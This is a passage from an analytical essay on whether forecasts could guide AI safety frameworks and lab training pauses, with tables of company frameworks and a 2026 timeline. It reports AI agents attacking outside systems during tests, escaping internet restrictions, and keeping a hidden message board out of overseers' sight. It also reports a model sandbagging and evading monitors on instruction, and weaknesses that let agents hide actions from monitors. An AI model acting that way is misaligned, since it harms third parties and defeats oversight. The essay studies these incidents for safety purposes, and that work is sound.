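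A regulator could still connect the two. The code requires each company to describe the safeguards needed at each tier. If a company expects to reach the next tier in six months but needs nine months to build the safeguards, its own figures imply that it should delay by three months or build them faster. This modest use of forecasting would depend on estimating when a capability will arrive, which forecasters can do better than estimating how many people it will kill.

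The public may not see the estimates, because companies give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Anthropic's public policy gives no date for any threshold, and the company uses separate documents to cover legal requirements that go beyond the policy. OpenAI's 2025 framework came out before the code was final.

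California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They have to explain how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how they reduce that risk. The law doesn't require them to estimate when a future model will become dangerous, or to pause training if they expect a model to become dangerous.

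| Document | Forecast required | Method | Probability stated? | Action attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Whether a model would stay below the dangerous level after a sixfold increase in effective compute | Tests with a safety buffer | No | Pause if safeguards weren't ready for the next level |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, research threshold | Whether AI progress will double in pace, if not already observed | Internal measures and judgement | No | Security and monitoring plans; outside review of heavily redacted reports |
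| Anthropic, version 3.4, when in the lead | Whether a rival will soon have a similar model | Judgement | No | Delay until there is a strong safety argument or the lead is gone |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Which risk levels future models will reach | Left to the Preparedness team | No | Safeguards ready before a model reaches the critical level |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None for its main thresholds | Capability tests | No | No deployment without safeguards; a halt at the critical level |
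| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Implicitly, how far a model could improve before the next test | Early-warning tests | No | A response plan |
| EU code | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | The company's choice, with reasons | Optional | None tied to the date; action if risk will foreseeably become unacceptable soon |
| California's SB 53 | None | Does not apply | No | The developer must follow its own framework |

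## Company warnings and training pauses in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its frontier training over safety concerns. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the company's first such pause. Anthropic paused some of its training around the same time, and OpenAI paused again in September. Neither company published a probability before any of these decisions. They reacted to test results and security incidents, and it is much less clear whether a forecast would have made them act sooner.

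### Two warnings in 2025

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In June 2025 the company warned that its coming models were approaching High in biology, and in July it gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In December it said it would plan as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

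The public therefore had about one month's notice in biology and two months' in cybersecurity, though OpenAI's staff may have known sooner. Both periods are much shorter than the five months' notice that a forecast from small models could give in the earlier example of a 150-day run.

Nobody can score these warnings, because "approaching" has no date attached and a company could sensibly plan as though a model might reach High whether it thought the chance was 5% or 80%. If OpenAI had instead given a 70% chance in June 2025 that it would rate a model High in biology by the end of September, its Brier score would have been 0.09. The outside forecasters in Epoch AI's survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating in 2025 and would have scored 0.49 on that question, though one question proves little about anyone's skill.

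The warnings were still useful in practice. OpenAI recalls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that in June 2025 it also set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and extra security. These steps did not require agreement on a probability, but OpenAI could not have tied a pause to the warning because there was no figure to compare with a trigger level.

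### What OpenAI knew when it paused

OpenAI doesn't appear to have given any similar public notice that a model was nearing Critical in cybersecurity. The table shows the evidence OpenAI cited at each step in 2026.

| Date | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents attacked outside systems during a test | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release |
| August 7 | Tests and experts could not rule out Critical for Astra | Pause in Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
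| August 18 | The same, plus early signs from newer models | Largest planned run stays on hold |
| August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place | A large run restarts |
| September 1–3 | More tests confirmed Critical; OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient | Release of Astra |
| September 20 | An agent in training got around internet restrictions | That run stops |
| September 25 | The same incident | Wider pause for the most capable models |
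| October 1 | Attack tests on the new defences, with the flaws they found fixed | Training resumes |

The July attack on Hugging Face did not involve Astra and was separate from the Astra finding. After the attack, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

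The finding about Astra came from tests in the first days of August. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced the finding the next day and told the White House it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

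"Cannot rule out" is a judgment about test results from an existing model, not a prediction about a future run. Confirmation took another 25 days. The flaws in older tests might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI wrote a new test from 20 flaws that had only recently become public. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

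Expectations played some part in the August decisions. OpenAI wrote that signals from upcoming models showed the need for a broader approach, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But both statements also described models that OpenAI had already trained, and the company didn't say how likely it thought larger models were to be worse.

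### The run that OpenAI held back

Of these cases, the hold on the largest planned run comes closest to a decision based on a conditional forecast. The run had not happened yet, so OpenAI had to infer its dangers from smaller ones. On August 18 it said it would use smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behavior, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (whether a model does what people intend) before going ahead. Many other Astra and cybersecurity projects also remained paused until they met a tougher security standard, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

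Ten days later OpenAI restarted what it called "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused". This was probably the same run, although the company didn't use the word "largest" again. It announced the restart on September 1, in the post that confirmed Astra was Critical. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI gave a narrower reason for restarting than for waiting. In August it had wanted evidence of alignment from smaller runs. In September it wrote that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It didn't publish what the smaller runs had shown about the larger one, so outsiders can't tell whether it restarted because those runs supplied the evidence or just because the security work was finished.

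OpenAI did publish some reassuring tests of Astra. In one, it gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. However, a test can miss rare behaviour that still turns up over a long training run. The large run was also meant to produce later versions of Astra, which might behave differently.

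Two days after announcing the restart, OpenAI released Astra and disclosed that it is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there (*Safety overview*, 2026). When researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on tests, it could do so without their monitors noticing. It sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks too. OpenAI found these failures mostly by instructing the model to hide, and in ordinary tests Astra broke security rules less often than Sol. But if models get better at hiding, good behaviour in a small training run becomes weaker evidence of how a model will behave in a large one.

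Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He also argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry had a shared set of safety standards.

### The pause in September

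The next surprise came on September 20, 23 days after the large run restarted, when an agent in a training run found a way past OpenAI's restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dates the wider pause to Friday, September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was also reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on government websites. The wider pause therefore lasted about six of the eleven days between the incident and the restart that followed.

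OpenAI explained the failure in terms of its safety case, the structured argument that a run is safe enough to continue. The company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Even if a forecaster had said in August that it was 95% likely to hold, OpenAI would have had to plan for the 5% chance that it would not. If a safety case depended on five independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, there would be a 23% chance that at least one was wrong.

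The company said it would never resume training the model, even though the training process had correctly penalised what the agent did. It hasn't made clear whether this was the model in the large August run. If it was, that run lasted about three weeks and then ended for good. Otherwise, the August run probably resumed with the rest on October 1.

Tests were again the basis for OpenAI's decision to resume training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

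Finding flaws shows that a search works, but not how many flaws remain. A lab could estimate the number remaining by comparing what two teams find. If each finds ten flaws and eight are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 8 = 12.5. The teams have found 12 between them, so probably at most one remains. If only two are the same, the estimated total is 50, with 32 still to find. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Teams made up of copies of one model would tend to find the same flaws, so the estimate would be too low. Even so, it would have given OpenAI an estimate of the remaining flaws to accompany its decision to resume.

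### How Anthropic handled Mythos

In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model could attack software. It released a safer version in June, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Anthropic also based this decision on what a trained model could do and gave no public probability, but the decision concerned release rather than training. A useful forecast would have compared the chance of a serious cyberattack after a general release with the chance after a limited one. Since Anthropic chose the limited release, nobody will learn how many attacks a general release in April would have caused. Few attacks in the following months could mean that the restriction worked or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic thought.

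A limited release mainly protects against malicious customers and does little about a model that causes harm by itself in a test. In late July Anthropic reported two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. A forecast conditional on how widely Anthropic released Mythos would not have covered this danger.

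Anthropic did not disclose its pause until around the beginning of September. In mid-August it had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both statements can be true, because the August statement was about whether a pause would be necessary with the safeguards in place, while the September disclosure was about what the company had done after the incidents. But anyone relying on the August statement could easily have misjudged whether Anthropic was slowing down.

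### What a company's own account can show

Most of what outsiders know about these pauses comes from the companies themselves. These accounts are good evidence of what a company decided, when it announced the decision, and what reasons it was willing to give. They are more convincing where they embarrass the company. OpenAI had little to gain from writing that its monitors had become less reliable or that its safety case had rested on a false assumption. OpenAI also concedes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

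The accounts are much weaker evidence that a pause was necessary, costly or effective. OpenAI hasn't published how much training it stopped, so a two-week pause could have delayed its next model by two weeks or by almost nothing. The company wrote of "great cost", but the only public estimate, $4 million to $15 million, is for the computing power it used to investigate the attack. OpenAI also can't show what the paused runs would have done if they had continued.

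Both companies also had reasons to look careful. They were preparing to go public, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Announcing that a model is dangerous also advertises its ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some investors in Anthropic wanted its chief executive to tone down such warnings, while another found them credible. Still, the pauses were not necessarily for show, since delaying a flagship model is expensive.

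Outside inspectors can settle some of these doubts. On October 22 METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the report but didn't announce the restart until the day after it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

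The dates also can't show whether pausing reduces risk. OpenAI had an incident about three weeks after it restarted the large run, but it had paused because its agents were already causing trouble. Comparing the months after pauses with other months would make pauses look dangerous, for the same reason that prices in a decision market can overstate the risk of pausing.

### A forecast trigger in June 2026

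Suppose that on June 1, 2026, OpenAI had asked forecasters, "If we train our next frontier model as planned, will we announce by August 31 that we cannot rule out Critical cybersecurity ability?" The answer would have been yes, because OpenAI announced this on August 7. If the question had asked whether OpenAI would announce that a model *was* Critical, the answer would have been no, because OpenAI did not confirm this until September 1. Moving the deadline by one day would have changed whether a forecaster who predicted the confirmation looked prescient or alarmist.

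Nobody published a forecast on either question, so any figure for June is a guess. No OpenAI model had reached Critical in the 30 months since the company published its framework. As a simple starting point, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives 3 ÷ (30 + 3 + 1), or about 9%, for the next three months. Forecasters would probably have given a higher figure, because OpenAI had first treated a model as High only in February, and Mythos Preview had shown in April how far cyber ability could jump ahead of its trend.

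A 10% trigger would then probably have fired at once, nearly ten weeks before OpenAI acted. A 50% trigger might well not have fired until the tests in August, when it would have added nothing to the test results. The trigger level matters more here than the forecasters' skill, and the right level is easy to choose in hindsight. A lab that set 10% triggers for every dangerous ability would also have paused for some abilities that never appeared.

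Even the early alarm would have been about Astra's ability, not about the models that carried out the attack in July. The attack happened during an evaluation, so pausing Astra's training would not have stopped it. It is also unclear whether stopping in June would have kept Astra below Critical, because OpenAI hasn't said how much of Astra's training was complete by then.

The trigger would have done more good if it had required a security review of every research environment. OpenAI took two weeks to make its first round of improvements after the July attack, so a review that began on June 1 might have finished in time. But the August improvements did not prevent the September failure, so the review might also have missed the problem.

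It would have been more useful to forecast how likely one of OpenAI's agents was to break into another organisation's systems by August 31 if testing continued under existing controls, and how likely if OpenAI first applied the safeguards it uses for customers. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. Its new monitoring, which provides part of that protection, adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. The two forecasts would have let OpenAI compare the avoided risk with the cost, which a forecast of Astra's ability would not have allowed.

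But outside forecasters would not have known the crucial fact that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes on a hidden message board for months before the attack. Staff who disclosed the notes at a security conference in August said the company hadn't noticed them. At the time, OpenAI closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Its tests had also missed problems. In July it described returning a model to internal use with better monitoring, after the model had taken misaligned actions that the tests before its first deployment had not caught.

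Evaluators with access to all of OpenAI's records, as Abaluck proposes, might have found the message board in June. The discovery would have given them good reason to raise their forecast, but it would have justified stopping the agents whatever the forecast was, so reading the logs would have been more useful in this case than forecasting.

Forecasts could be more useful when nobody has found a problem yet. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents could give a probability for each main assumption. Forecasters would also have plenty of outcomes to practise on. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so questions about how many such incidents will follow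 a given security change could resolve within weeks.
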